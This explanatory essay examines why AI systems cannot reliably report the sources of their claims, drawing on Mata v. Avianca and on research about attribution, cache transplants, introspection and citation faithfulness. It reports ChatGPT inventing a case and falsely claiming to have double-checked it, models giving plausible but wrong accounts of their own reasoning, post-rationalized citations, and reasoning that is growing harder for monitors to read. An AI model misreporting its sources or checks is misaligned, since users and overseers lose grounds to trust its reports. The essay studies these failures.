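# Accountability and auditability when AI systems cannot reliably report the sources of what they say

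## What the source of a model's claim is, and why people ask for it later

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes text piece by piece using statistical patterns it acquired from a very large body of earlier writing. It can state a fact correctly even though nothing in the program records which document the fact came from. This matters little in casual use, but it matters more once a law firm, police force or hospital puts the statement into a document that other people rely on, because somebody may later ask what the statement was based on, and the organisation will have to answer.

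A federal court in Manhattan faced this problem in 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a serving cart, and the airline asked the court to dismiss the suit because he had filed it too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had suspended the time limit. He asked ChatGPT for decisions supporting that argument, and it produced several, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, a case no court had decided.

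Schwartz also questioned ChatGPT about its own output and later gave the court screenshots. The law firm Hinshaw's *New York Lawyer Who Cited Non-Existent Cases Generated by ChatGPT* (2023) quotes his three questions: whether *Varghese* was a real case, "What is your source", and whether the other cases were fake. The reply to the second question, which Mind Matters (2023) printed, contained an apology for earlier confusion, a statement that "double-checking" had confirmed the case, and the names of two commercial legal databases, Westlaw and LexisNexis, where it could supposedly be found. Avianca's lawyers searched Westlaw and found nothing. ChatGPT had not double-checked the case. The programmer Willison pointed out in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused* that it had no ability to do so, and guessed that the phrase appeared because people often write it when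 asked whether they are sure.

The screenshots are undated, so nobody outside the conversation knows when Schwartz asked these questions. In his first sworn account, *Affidavit* (2023), Schwartz wrote that ChatGPT had "provided its legal source and assured the reliability of its content", which suggests that it reassured him before he filed anything. Less than two weeks later, he declared that he had asked only after Judge Castel threatened sanctions, when the fake cases were already before the court and he already suspected the answer. In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), Castel treated the shifting accounts as evidence of bad faith.

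Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty jointly on Schwartz, their firm, and Peter LoDuca, the colleague who had signed the filings. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge named as the author of a fake opinion. Castel penalized the lawyers for their own conduct and saw nothing inherently improper in a lawyer's using a reliable AI tool. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who presents a paper to the court certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the paper's legal claims. LoDuca had read none of the cases he cited. Schwartz had looked for *Varghese* and failed to find it, but did not say so when the court demanded a copy. Both men stood by the cases for weeks after Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find them, and Castel wrote that the record would look quite different had the two admitted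 what they had done in March or April.

Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of such filings, and Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, put its total at 2,334 cases in late November 2026. The number of cases fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters of that year, with 117 in the fourth quarter by then. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and does not think the total is large, all things considered. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, according to Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. A fabricated citation gives the reader something to look up, so it is easier to catch than a wrong statement with no citation, which may go unnoticed.

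### How a deployed model produces an answer

Schwartz told the judge that he had thought ChatGPT was a "super search engine". Fortune (2023) quotes him as believing that the site drew its cases from "some source I did not have access to". The mistake is natural, but a language model has no index of documents like the one a search engine uses to link each result to its source.

A language model starts as a large set of numbers, called weights, with arbitrary values. During training, software runs passages of text through the model, compares its predictions of the next word with the word that actually follows, and adjusts the weights to make the right word slightly more probable. Over a vast amount of text, these small adjustments encode grammar, style and many facts in the weights. But every document adjusts the same weights, and training ordinarily leaves no record of which document caused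 which adjustment. *DebugLM* (2026), which proposes building such a record into the model itself, describes the explicit link to the training data as lost once training has compressed the data into weights.

A model's *parametric knowledge* is what it can state from its weights alone, with no document supplied. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) notes from earlier work that larger models recall more, and that models recall a fact better the more often it appeared in training.

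When someone uses the model, it also receives an input called the prompt. The user sees only the part they typed, but the surrounding software usually adds the provider's standing instructions and the earlier turns of the conversation, and it may add documents. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), software searches a collection, such as a firm's own files or the open web, and pastes the passages it finds into the prompt before the model answers. The software can also add files the user uploads and results from tools, such as a calculator or a database query.

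The model then generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses everything in the prompt to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability falls on "Paris". After the opening of a legal citation, much of the probability falls on numbers that look like volume and page numbers, whether or not there is a case at that page, so the same procedure produces both real and invented citations.

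The model answers a later question about sources by the same procedure. A *source report* is the new text it generates when someone asks where its answer came from. Internal state left over from the first answer can shape this report, as *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) showed for short factual questions, but nothing guarantees that the report matches the process that produced the answer.

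Several parties usually stand between the training text and the person who reads the result. A developer trains the model. A provider develops an AI system or puts it on the market. The provider may be the developer or another company, such as a legal software vendor, that builds its product on the developer's model. The deployer uses the system in its own work, and the user types the question. In *Mata*, OpenAI was both developer and provider, the law firm was the deployer and Schwartz was the user. The evidence of a claim's source is split among these parties. Only the developer can inspect the training data, and many developers refuse to describe it precisely. The provider's software assembled the full prompt. The deployer has the finished document and whatever part of the conversation somebody kept.

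### Three meanings of "source"

The question "What is your source?" is ambiguous. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, observed that two research communities had been using "attribution" for different tasks. One looks for documents that confirm an output, while the other looks for the training documents that led the model to produce it. Documents supplied in the prompt are a third kind of source, and it helps to distinguish all three.

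A *supporting source* is a document that backs up a claim, whether or not the model used it. Worledge and colleagues list several ways to test for this. The document may contain the claim word for word, a paraphrase that is true under the same conditions, or text from which the claim logically follows. Each test compares only the two texts, so the same documents would support the same sentence if a different model produced it. A document on the same topic as a claim does not necessarily support it. *DataDignity* (2026) illustrates this with 3,537 fabricated encyclopedia articles and decoys that keep an article's topic but omit the fact that answers the question, so they closely resemble the answer without supporting it.

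A *training source* is a document in the training data that helped cause the model to make the claim. The test for one compares the model with a version trained without the document. Let $D$ be the training data, $s$ one document in it, and $x$ the question. The actual model answers $y = M_D(x)$, and the model trained without $s$ answers $y' = M_{D \setminus s}(x)$. On one version of the test, $s$ contributed if $y'$ does not support the claim in $y$. Worledge and colleagues use the example of the moon's diameter, which the model gives as 3,475 kilometres. If leaving out a document changes the answer to "at least 3,000 kilometres", the document contributed. If the answer becomes "3,475,000 metres", the document did not contribute, because the content is the same. The more usual version measures how much the removal changes the probability that the model gives to its original answer, so it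 can detect influences that don't change the answer's meaning. Retraining a large model once for every document is infeasible, so researchers estimate these effects.

A *context source* is material that was in the model's input when it answered, such as a retrieved page, an uploaded file or a tool result, whether or not the model used it. Software handled this material as a separate document moments before the answer, so it can keep the material's *provenance*, the documented history of where a piece of text came from and what happened to it. The survey *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) makes its main distinction between systems that preserve provenance, as RAG systems commonly do, and methods that must infer it for training data.

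### Cases that pull the three apart

Thousands of pages state that Paris is the capital of France, and any of them can serve as a supporting source. The removal test, however, implies that none of them contributed to the model's answer, because the model would still say "Paris" if any single page were removed. Yet the pages together plainly taught the model the fact. It seems sensible to apply the test to groups of documents, and to accept that a document can help cause an answer even if the answer would have been the same without it. Naming one page as *the* training source would still be arbitrary.

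Rare claims are easier to trace. The nonsense term "vegetative electron microscopy" has appeared in published papers, and Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to two articles from the 1950s, where a faulty scan had joined words from neighbouring columns. Two Iranian papers used it again in 2017 and 2019, apparently because of a mistranslation, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a dot. Snoswell and colleagues then gave snippets of the original articles to a series of models. GPT-3 consistently completed them with the term, while the earlier GPT-2 and BERT did not. The researchers compared what outsiders know of the models' training data and concluded that the most likely source was Common Crawl, a collection of scraped web pages that runs to millions of gigabytes. Even for such a distinctive phrase,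 they identified only a probable dataset, not the page the model learned it from.

A different difficulty arises when a claim combines several documents, because no single one contains it. Suppose one file gives the date on which a lease ends, another gives the notice period, and the model states the last day for giving notice. That date follows only from both files and a rule for counting days, which the model may have supplied from parametric knowledge. Worledge and colleagues note that a claim about how well a drug works may likewise need all the relevant studies, where a single one would mislead. They handle some of these cases by splitting a sentence into clauses, each with its own source, but that does not help with the lease date, which is a single claim. If the date is wrong, both files may still be accurate and the error may be in how the model combined them, and there is no document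 to consult for that step.

A model may also give a true answer when it has a supporting document it did not need. In the example from Afendulev and colleagues, a model answers "Paris" both when it has a document stating that Paris is the capital of France and when its document is about something irrelevant. In the first case, the document is a context source and a supporting source, and a citation to it would pass a check, but the model could have given the answer without it. Running the question again without the document shows that the model did not need it. It cannot show that the document played no part the first time, since either the document or the weights would have sufficed. The difference matters more for a tax rate or a dosage that changes than for a capital, because a deployer may assume that replacing the file will replace the answer.

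*Varghese* is the opposite case, a claim that had causes but no supporting source. The decision was attributed to a real court, whose clerk confirmed that it was not authentic. Castel found that its docket number belonged to a real immigration-related case, *Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General*, and that its page citation fell within a real decision of another court. The three judges on its panel exist, though one of them sits on a different court of appeals. It cited a case called *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, and the Supreme Court did decide a case of that name, but on another question. The likeliest explanation is that the model learned the form of an opinion and plausible parts to fill it from training on many real judgments, though nobody has traced those parts to particular documents. The prompt contributed too, since Schwartz had asked for cases in which bankruptcy extended the deadline,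 and he got cases that fit that description.

Support does not guarantee truth either. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that researchers recently made up a disease and put information about it online, and chatbots then presented it as real. Anyone who checked those answers against the planted material would have found that it supported them. Because support is only as reliable as the source, Worledge and colleagues let users of their framework rank trustworthy sources above questionable ones.

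### What people want a source for

People who later ask for the source of a model's claim usually want to check the claim, correct it, find other outputs with the same error, or assign fault. Each purpose requires different evidence.

Checking a claim requires only a source that supports it, whether or not the model ever processed that source. Avianca's lawyers did not need access to ChatGPT; they looked for the cases and reported, two weeks after the filing, that they could not find them. Schwartz's firm had no account with either database named in the chatbot's reply, but he knew of free sites where he could enter a citation. *Attributing and situating knowledge cannot be left to language models* (Radu and Rocher, 2026) adds that, for scholars, citations also credit the people who had an idea and place a claim among earlier research. A supporting document found afterwards may do neither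 if it repeats someone else's finding without saying so.

Correcting an error requires knowing its cause. If a RAG system quoted an outdated price list, the deployer can replace the list. If the error is in the weights, the deployer can do little beyond adding a warning or a better document to the prompt, and the developer's options are also poor. Snoswell and colleagues point out that filtering training data for "vegetative electron microscopy" would also remove legitimate references to the term, including their own article about it. They found that the error persisted in later models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. An invention like *Varghese* has no faulty document to remove, so the correction has to address a tendency of the model or a working practice that lets its output through unread.

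To find other outputs with the same error, a deployer starts from the cause and traces which outputs it affected. A wrong figure in a shared file may have entered every answer that drew on the file, and the deployer can find those answers only if it knows which prompts contained the file. Without such a record, it has to guess how the error was worded. That was easy for "vegetative electron microscopy", a fixed phrase that Google Scholar found in 22 papers by April 2025, but a mistaken dosage or a misstated legal rule can be worded in many ways.

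Assigning fault requires the widest range of information, because it concerns what people did. The training text may have been wrong, the provider's search may have fetched the wrong page, the deployer may have used the system for unsuitable work, or the user may have ignored a warning. Worledge and colleagues quote earlier researchers who call source tracing vital for assigning ethical and legal responsibility. *Mata* suggests that this is sometimes too strong. Castel did not need to know which texts had shaped the fake opinions, and did not know, because the lawyers had a duty to check the opinions regardless. Radu and Rocher take a similar view of research, arguing that models cannot be held accountable and that researchers who use generated text remain responsible for every claim in it. But OpenAI, whose product wrote the fake cases, was not a party to *Mata*, and the order does not divide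 blame between the company and the lawyers. A dispute over that division would have needed more evidence about the system, though theorists disagree about how far responsibility depends on a traceable record.

A *log* is a record of a model's inputs and outputs, made at the time by the surrounding software. *Auditability* is how far an outsider can establish from evidence what a system did and on what basis. *Accountability* is an organisation's obligation to explain its conduct to someone entitled to question it, and to bear the consequences. Schwartz attached a history of prompts and replies to his June declaration, which gave Castel something close to a log. Castel could see from it how requests such as "show me more cases" had led to more inventions. But for the exchange in which Schwartz asked whether *Varghese* was real, Castel had only undated screenshots and two accounts from the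 same witness.

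## What happens when a model is asked for its source

When Schwartz asked for ChatGPT's source, it named two databases that did not contain *Varghese*, but one bad answer does not make source reports worthless in general. The broader case against them starts from how models learn and produce text, and it has three premises:

1. Ordinary training does not tie a fact to the identity of the documents that taught it.
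2. A model generates a source report in the same way as any other text.
3. Nothing in the process checks the report against what happened.

If all three premises hold, a model's report of its source may still be true, but we have little reason to expect it to be. However, each premise faces an objection, and the objections limit what the argument can establish.

### The premises and their weak points

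Given the first premise, a model has nothing to look up when someone asks for a training source. Researchers have trained models specifically to name their training documents, but this is not standard practice. A model can still learn an attribution that appears in many documents, such as the thousands of pages that attribute "To be, or not to be" to *Hamlet*, and repeat it correctly. *Hamlet* is a supporting source for the quotation, but the model may have learned the line from essays and quotation sites, and it would name the play either way. For a well-known claim, a source report can therefore be a good place to start looking for support, even if it doesn't show where the model learned the claim. For an obscure claim, the model may never have seen the right attribution, and the most probable continuation may be a title that merely sounds right.

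The first premise also doesn't apply to context sources, which are usually still in the prompt when the user asks about them a moment later.

The second premise is true, but it proves less than it seems to, because a model generates its correct statements in the same way. A report's value as evidence depends on whether the thing reported helped produce it. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) develops this point for statements that models make about themselves, using ideas from the philosophy of testimony. Its *reference condition* requires that the "I" in a report refer to the system that produces the report. Its *causation condition* requires that the reported state help produce the report. A recording of someone saying that it is raining fails the causation condition. It may be accurate when played, but it gives the listener no information about today's weather, because today's weather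 did not help produce it. The natural test is whether the report would have been different if the state had been different and the prompt had stayed the same.

ChatGPT's claim to have "double-checked" *Varghese* seems to fail both conditions. ChatGPT had made no check that could have caused the sentence. And if Willison was right that the phrase came from human writing, its "I" fits a human writer better than it fits the program.

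Šekrst traced a similar pattern in two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo 2, whose developers have released intermediate versions. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in Pythia's 383 billion tokens of training text, but it occurs about 2,664 times per billion tokens in the example dialogues that taught OLMo 2 to act as an assistant. The finished OLMo 2 model denied being conscious in 23 of 25 replies to a direct question. When Šekrst told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it asserted that it was conscious in 19 of 25. When asked for a diary entry as itself, it described a human life in 24 of 25. Its account of itself depends a great deal on how the question is put. However, the largest of these models has only 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights), tiny by current standards, and the questions concerned consciousness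 rather than sources. Šekrst also accepts that fully explaining a sentence's wording does not settle whether some internal state also contributed to it.

The third premise concerns the later stages of training, in which people commonly compare two finished answers and training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. These raters see only text. Šekrst points out that this procedure would not detect a false report about a model's internal state, so the model would go on giving the report just as often. A careful rater could at least check whether a document named as a source exists and supports the claim. That would push models towards naming real and relevant documents, which helps users check claims, but it would not make the reports more accurate about where the model got the claim.

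One reply is that a developer knows which documents were in a prompt, so it could train a model to report those sources correctly. Another is that a report could depend on the right internal state even if nobody had checked it or trained the model to make it do so. Experiments would be needed to show whether it does.

### An experiment on how models report a source

In October 2026, Afendulev and colleagues tested this for the simplest kind of source report, in which a model states whether its answer came from a document in the prompt or from parametric knowledge. Their method relies on a software component called the *key-value cache*.

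A model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token with the earlier keys to determine how much weight to give each earlier value, then combines the values. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the software stores them in a cache instead of computing them again. Each cache entry depends on the preceding text as well as on its own token, so the word "Paris" gets different entries after a sentence about France than after a sentence about snow.

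The researchers took 155 candidate facts of eight kinds, including capitals, chemical symbols and book authors, and wrote seven one-sentence documents for each. For the capital of France, one document stated the truth. Others named a false capital such as Tokyo, gave a fact about another country, or said that snow had melted on the hills. The researchers tested four open models, two from the OLMo family and two from the Qwen family, with between 7 and 32 billion parameters. They instructed each model to use a relevant document even if it contradicted the model's own knowledge, and otherwise to answer from that knowledge. They then asked for the source of the answer, which the model could report as "context" or "knowledge". A model given the Tokyo sentence was expected to answer "Tokyo" and report "context". With the snow sentence, it was expected to answer "Paris" and report "knowledge".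 The researchers kept only the runs in which a model gave both the expected answer and the expected report, and called these runs eligible.

A model could arrive at a report of its source in several ways. It could reread the document to check for the answer, judge whether the answer fits what it learned in training, or draw on a trace that the earlier computation left in the cache. To separate these possibilities, the researchers altered the cache after the model had answered and before they asked about the source.

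The researchers first removed the document's entries from the model's cache or replaced them with those of a different document, leaving the entries for the question and answer unchanged. This changed 0% of the reports on all four models. A model that had taken "Tokyo" from a document still reported "context" when the document in its cache was about another country, although it could quote the new document when asked. Reports of "knowledge" also stayed the same when the researchers inserted a document that stated the model's own answer. The models evidently did not reread the document to produce their reports.

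Next, the researchers left the document's cache entries alone and replaced those for the question and answer. They copied these entries between runs that had the same question and answer but different documents, for instance from a run where "Paris" followed a sentence about France to one where it followed the sentence about snow. In 100% of eligible cases on all four models, the report matched the run that the entries came from. A model with a supporting document still in its cache now reported "knowledge", and a model with only the snow sentence reported "context". Copying entries from a run with the same kind of document changed no reports. The text was identical before and after each copy, so a judgement about whether the answer fitted the model's knowledge cannot fully explain the reports either.

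The result held up well on longer material. With paragraphs from Wikipedia, reports followed the transplanted entries in 97.2% to 100% of cases, and at least 98.4% of "context" reports stayed the same when the researchers removed or replaced a paragraph that had supplied a false answer. Transplanting only the question's entries had a much less consistent effect. In one comparison it changed only 14.2% of the larger Qwen model's reports, so the trace seems to be spread over both the question and the answer.

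Afendulev and colleagues also changed the reports without a transplant. On the two smaller models, they calculated the average difference between cached values in runs with a supporting document and in runs with an irrelevant one. Adding or subtracting three times this difference changed 98.9% to 100% of the reports, whereas random changes of the same size changed at most 1.1%. They then applied the difference while the model was still answering and told it to use the opposite source. This moved 71% of the smaller OLMo model's answers and 51% of the smaller Qwen model's from the document to memory, and 85% and 73% from memory to the document. What determines the report is therefore related to what determines the answer.

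This is good evidence that source reports are not mere guesswork. In Šekrst's terms, a state left over from answering does help produce the report. That state might record that the model used the document, or only that a relevant document was available. Afendulev and colleagues leave this question open. In the Paris example, the model will report "context" even though it did not need the document. If the state records only availability, the report is accurate about what was in the prompt but may be misleading about what produced the answer.

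The researchers do not claim that source reports are accurate in general. The 100% figure measures how often the report followed the transplant, and it covers only runs that had started with the expected report. For most combinations of model and document, 92% to 100% of runs qualified, so the unaltered models did well on this task. But the task was easy, with short documents, one wording of the source question and two possible replies. A deployed system may combine a dozen passages with parametric knowledge in one paragraph, and neither "context" nor "knowledge" would correctly describe the source of that paragraph. "Knowledge" also names no document, so the experiment has no bearing on the first premise.

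The experiment also suggests that an auditor would learn little from such a report. Anyone who could see the instructions, the document and the question could have worked out the expected reply without asking the model. The report would add something only if it revealed actual use of the document, which remains unproven.

### Asking again after the conversation has ended

Afendulev and colleagues asked their question immediately after the model answered, while the original cache still existed. An investigator usually asks days or months later, when the provider's software has probably deleted the cache. What follows is inferred from how the cache works and was not tested in their experiments.

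The entries depend only on the text and the weights, so loading the complete transcript into the same model should roughly reproduce them. Random token selection doesn't affect this, because the transcript already fixes every token of the answer. However, in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) found that some of their reruns did not reproduce saved internal values within the tolerance they had set. Small numerical differences probably matter little to an effect as strong as the one Afendulev and colleagues found, but nobody has checked.

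Suppose a hospital employee uploads a treatment guideline and gets an answer from it, and the software later deletes the file but keeps the conversation. When someone reopens the conversation and asks for the source, the model processes the old question and answer again without the guideline. The new entries will resemble those of a run that never had a document, so the model may well report that it answered from its own knowledge. Removing the document had no effect in the experiment because the researchers preserved the original question-and-answer entries, but reopening a conversation does not preserve them.

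The same problem arises if the provider's standing instructions are missing or the provider has replaced the model. New weights produce new entries, and the model reporting on the answer is no longer the one that gave it. In the most extreme case, a user pastes an old answer into a new conversation and asks where it came from. The model then has only the text of the answer, and can only judge what kind of source such text usually has.

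Models have trouble even with the simpler question of who supplied a piece of text. Psychologists call the ability to tell what one perceived from what one imagined *reality monitoring*. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapted a standard test of this ability for six open models. Each model received either a pair of words or one word to which it had to add a second. It then had to state whether the second word had come from outside or from itself. When asked straight after each pair, the models recognised their own words 100% of the time, because those words were in the text they were processing.

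The researchers then had the models work through 10 or 20 pairs before asking about sources. Accuracy fell to 47.57% for the models' own words and 66.42% for words the researchers had supplied, where guessing would give 50%. Without corrective feedback the figures were 38.46% and 76.34%, so the models tended to attribute their own words to the user. Their stated confidence did not predict whether they were right. Performance was near-perfect in the study by Afendulev and colleagues, but that study involved one question at a time and excluded runs that began with the wrong report. Long working conversations are probably closer to the test with 10 or 20 pairs. An organisation that has kept the conversation can check the transcript to see who contributed each word, instead of asking the model.

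### Evidence that models can and cannot observe their own processing

Reporting a source is an instance of what researchers call introspection, roughly the ability to report accurately on one's own internal states. If models were good at introspection in general, we could be more optimistic about their source reports outside the narrow conditions tested so far.

Some of the best-known evidence in favour comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, recorded a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text, as it responded to a request about a particular word. Subtracting the average activations for other words left a pattern that stood for the word's concept. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts", added the pattern to its activations during an unrelated conversation,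 and asked whether it noticed an injected thought.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have worked out the answer from its own words. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models claimed to detect one. An internal state can therefore cause a correct report about itself, but it usually doesn't, even in favourable conditions. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best among the models tested, so newer models may do better. But both are now well behind the state of the art, and the rate for current models could be higher or lower than 20%.

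In another experiment, Lindsey forced a model to say an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model normally said that it was an accident. When Lindsey injected the concept of bread into its activations before the forced word, the model more often accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason for having thought of bread. Injecting the concept after the word did not have this effect. As in the transplant experiment, the model's account of its earlier output depended on an earlier internal state, so it was more than a guess from the visible text. But the account was wrong whenever that state was misleading, and the invented reason gave no sign of the error.

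Lederman and Mahowald (2026) questioned what the injection experiments measure. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, they repeated the experiments on two very large open models with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, the Qwen model detected up to 53.9% of injections but correctly named at most 13.9%. For Llama, the maximums were 31.7% and 12.9%. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it answered "apple" 74.8% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these models can detect that something unusual has happened without detecting what it was, and fill in the content with a common, concrete word. If source reports work in a similar way, a model might detect that a legal citation was unfamiliar but be unable to tell where it came from. It would then presumably name a typical source, such as Westlaw for an American legal citation.

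Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that models detect even the injection itself. They added a condition that left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had passed the original test, frequently classified these trials as injections too. The models still could not distinguish injection from manipulation through the prompt when the latter was offered as a third option. They may therefore be reacting to anything irregular. Singh and colleagues had no access to the Claude models that Lindsey used, so their results weaken Lindsey's interpretation without refuting it.

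Their other objection bears on whether a model can report if it answered from memory or from a document. Earlier researchers had given models a fact that contradicted what the models had learned, and had measured from the activations how strongly each model favoured the remembered answer and the supplied one. The models could predict these measurements to some extent, which looked like introspection. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers whose only input was two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and these did at least as well without any information about the model's internal processing. On one measurement for Gemma-3-27B, the classifiers were right 57% of the time and the model 48%. The classifiers probably relied on cues such as how often a name appears in text, since models remember common facts better. A model could likewise be right that it had answered from memory just because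 models answer that sort of question from memory.

To count a report as introspection, Singh and colleagues require *privileged access*: the report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could recover from the input alone. They also require *second-order computation*, in which the model represents something about its own states, such as "I was guessing". The transplants by Afendulev and colleagues show that a source report depends on more than the visible words at the moment of asking, but not that the model represents its own use of a source. In ordinary runs, the prompt also contained enough to predict the report. The source trace is therefore an internal cause of the report, but it doesn't establish introspection in this stricter sense.

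Other studies test whether models can predict their own behaviour. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) finds that they can. Its test, Introspect-Bench, includes tasks where a model predicts a particular word in its own reply, or which side of an ethical dilemma it will choose after reasoning. On average, models predicted their own outputs better than other models predicted them, with a gap that would arise by chance about 2% of the time (p = 0.021). In one task, the model works backwards from a reply, as it would when reporting a source, and picks which of five wordings of a question produced it. Scores ranged from about 36% to 61%, where guessing would give 20%, so models still made many errors with only five options to choose from.

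An advantage of this kind may not require a model to observe its internal states. Lindsey cites earlier work arguing that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and that each model is most similar to itself, which would explain the advantage.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, used stricter comparisons and found very little self-knowledge in models. They measured how often models behaved in certain ways, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objected, and asked the models to predict these rates under different conditions. Predictions from a general description correlated with actual behaviour at 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Showing a model the exact test questions raised this to 0.24. But the same model predicted its own behaviour about as well (0.28) when asked about "capable AI agents in general", and other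 models' answers about themselves predicted it better (0.35). The most capable models in the study were no better at identifying which tendencies were their own.

For harmful behaviours, models consistently gave rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar did not study source reports, but if the same bias affects source reports, one would expect models to overstate how carefully they had checked something, as ChatGPT did with *Varghese*.

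These two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. Introspect-Bench mostly concerns what a model is about to produce, and the relevant computation may already be under way when the question arrives. Blandfort and Pawar asked about habits across many situations, which a model has no obvious way to observe. A question about the source of a past answer can resemble either case. The cache contains relevant traces when the question immediately follows the answer, but a question about training sources concerns events during training, which the model cannot recover by attending to the current conversation.

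A model can give a plausible but wrong description of its own process. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that a Claude model, when asked how it had added two numbers, described the method taught in school, although it had computed the sum another way. Lindsey mentions such errors as a known failure of models to describe how they calculate. The sum was right and the described method was valid, so a user would have had no reason to be suspicious. A model can likewise name a real document that supports its correct answer but had no part in producing it.

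### Reading the activity without asking the model

Since a model's report may omit or distort what happened inside it, researchers also try to read the internal activity directly. The simplest tool is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to recover information from a model's activations. To compare a probe with a model's own answers, Rubin and colleagues gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, disturbed its activations during one of them, and asked the model which sentence it was. Early in training, the activations already contained the information but the model could not report it. The probe found the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model answered at the chance rate of 11.1%. In the finished base model, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%.

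The comparison is generous because the disturbance was four times the size of a typical activation. When Rubin and colleagues introduced the disturbance at a deeper layer, the finished model's score dropped to 37.7%. They also warn that a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds. The same caution would apply to a probe for sources.

Such a probe seems feasible, at least for the simple choice between document and memory. Afendulev and colleagues found that a small component of the cached state accounted for nearly all of the transplant's effect. When they transplanted the question-and-answer entries but restored this component to its original value, the share of changed reports fell from 100% to 1.1% on one model and 0% on the other. A tool could presumably read that component without asking the model anything. It would still be unclear whether the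 model had used the document or a relevant one was merely available.

Other tools turn a model's internal activity into words. Anthropic's Jacobian lens, or J-lens, reads out the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version, the J++ lens, which discards much of the noisy data that spoiled earlier readings. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original did, but they describe the work as preliminary. Such a lens might show that a model was representing a particular court or drug before it answered, but it would not identify the training document from which the model had learned about it.

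Anthropic's assessment of these methods is mixed. On December 3, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how networks work. The team now prioritizes research that can help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Inspecting models' internal activity directly is therefore more urgent. Anthropic already uses monitors that rely on translating this activity into text, but the team does not yet trust them enough to make them its main safeguard.

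These monitors are meant to catch misbehaviour, and a tool too unreliable to be the main safeguard against it would also be weak evidence in a dispute about sources. They also require access to the model's activations. A deployer that uses a model through a provider's online service normally receives only text, so it would depend on the provider to run the monitor and share the result.

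## Citations and visible reasoning as evidence of what produced an answer

A deployer that receives only text cannot inspect a model's activations, but it can often examine citations attached to individual sentences, or a *reasoning trace*, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. Both have an advantage over a source report requested later, because the model usually writes them while the documents are still in its prompt. They may still misrepresent how the model arrived at its answer. Researchers measure how often this happens by comparing citations with the pages they point to, or by planting material in the prompt and checking whether the model acknowledges it.

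### Correct citations and faithful citations

A citation is *correct* if the document supports the claim, and *faithful* if the model relied on the document to make the claim. Earlier researchers often treated these as one property. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, separated them and defined faithfulness formally. Let $A$ be the set of documents that a RAG system retrieves, and $c$ a claim in its answer. A citation of document $a$ for this claim is faithful if:

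1. $a$ is one of the documents in $A$;
2. $a$ supports $c$;
3. $a$ had a causal effect on $c$.

Under this definition, a faithful citation is always correct. But for an investigator, the causal condition matters even when the document does not support the claim. Suppose a guideline gives a dose of 2.5 mg, and the model misreads it, writes 25 mg and cites the guideline. The citation is incorrect, but it leads the investigator to the passage that the model misread.

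A citation can also be correct without being faithful, meaning that the cited document supports the claim but had no part in producing it. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, someone asks a RAG system for the capital of Germany, and the software gives the model one document stating that Berlin is the capital and another praising Berlin's nightlife. Suppose the model answers "Berlin" from parametric knowledge (what it learned in training), as it would have with no documents, then looks for a document containing that word and cites the one about the capital. Wallat and colleagues call this *post-rationalization*. The citation is correct, but it would have been incorrect if the model had picked the nightlife document. A reader cannot tell that this happened, because a model that had taken the answer from the document would have written the same sentence with the same citation.

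In some products, the model writes its whole answer, and separate software then searches for documents that support each sentence. These citations cannot be faithful, meaning they cannot reflect how the model reached its answer, because the software found the documents afterwards. In other products, the model itself cites documents from its prompt, which makes faithful citations possible but does not guarantee them. Both kinds of citation can look the same on the screen, so an auditor needs to find out from the provider how the product adds them.

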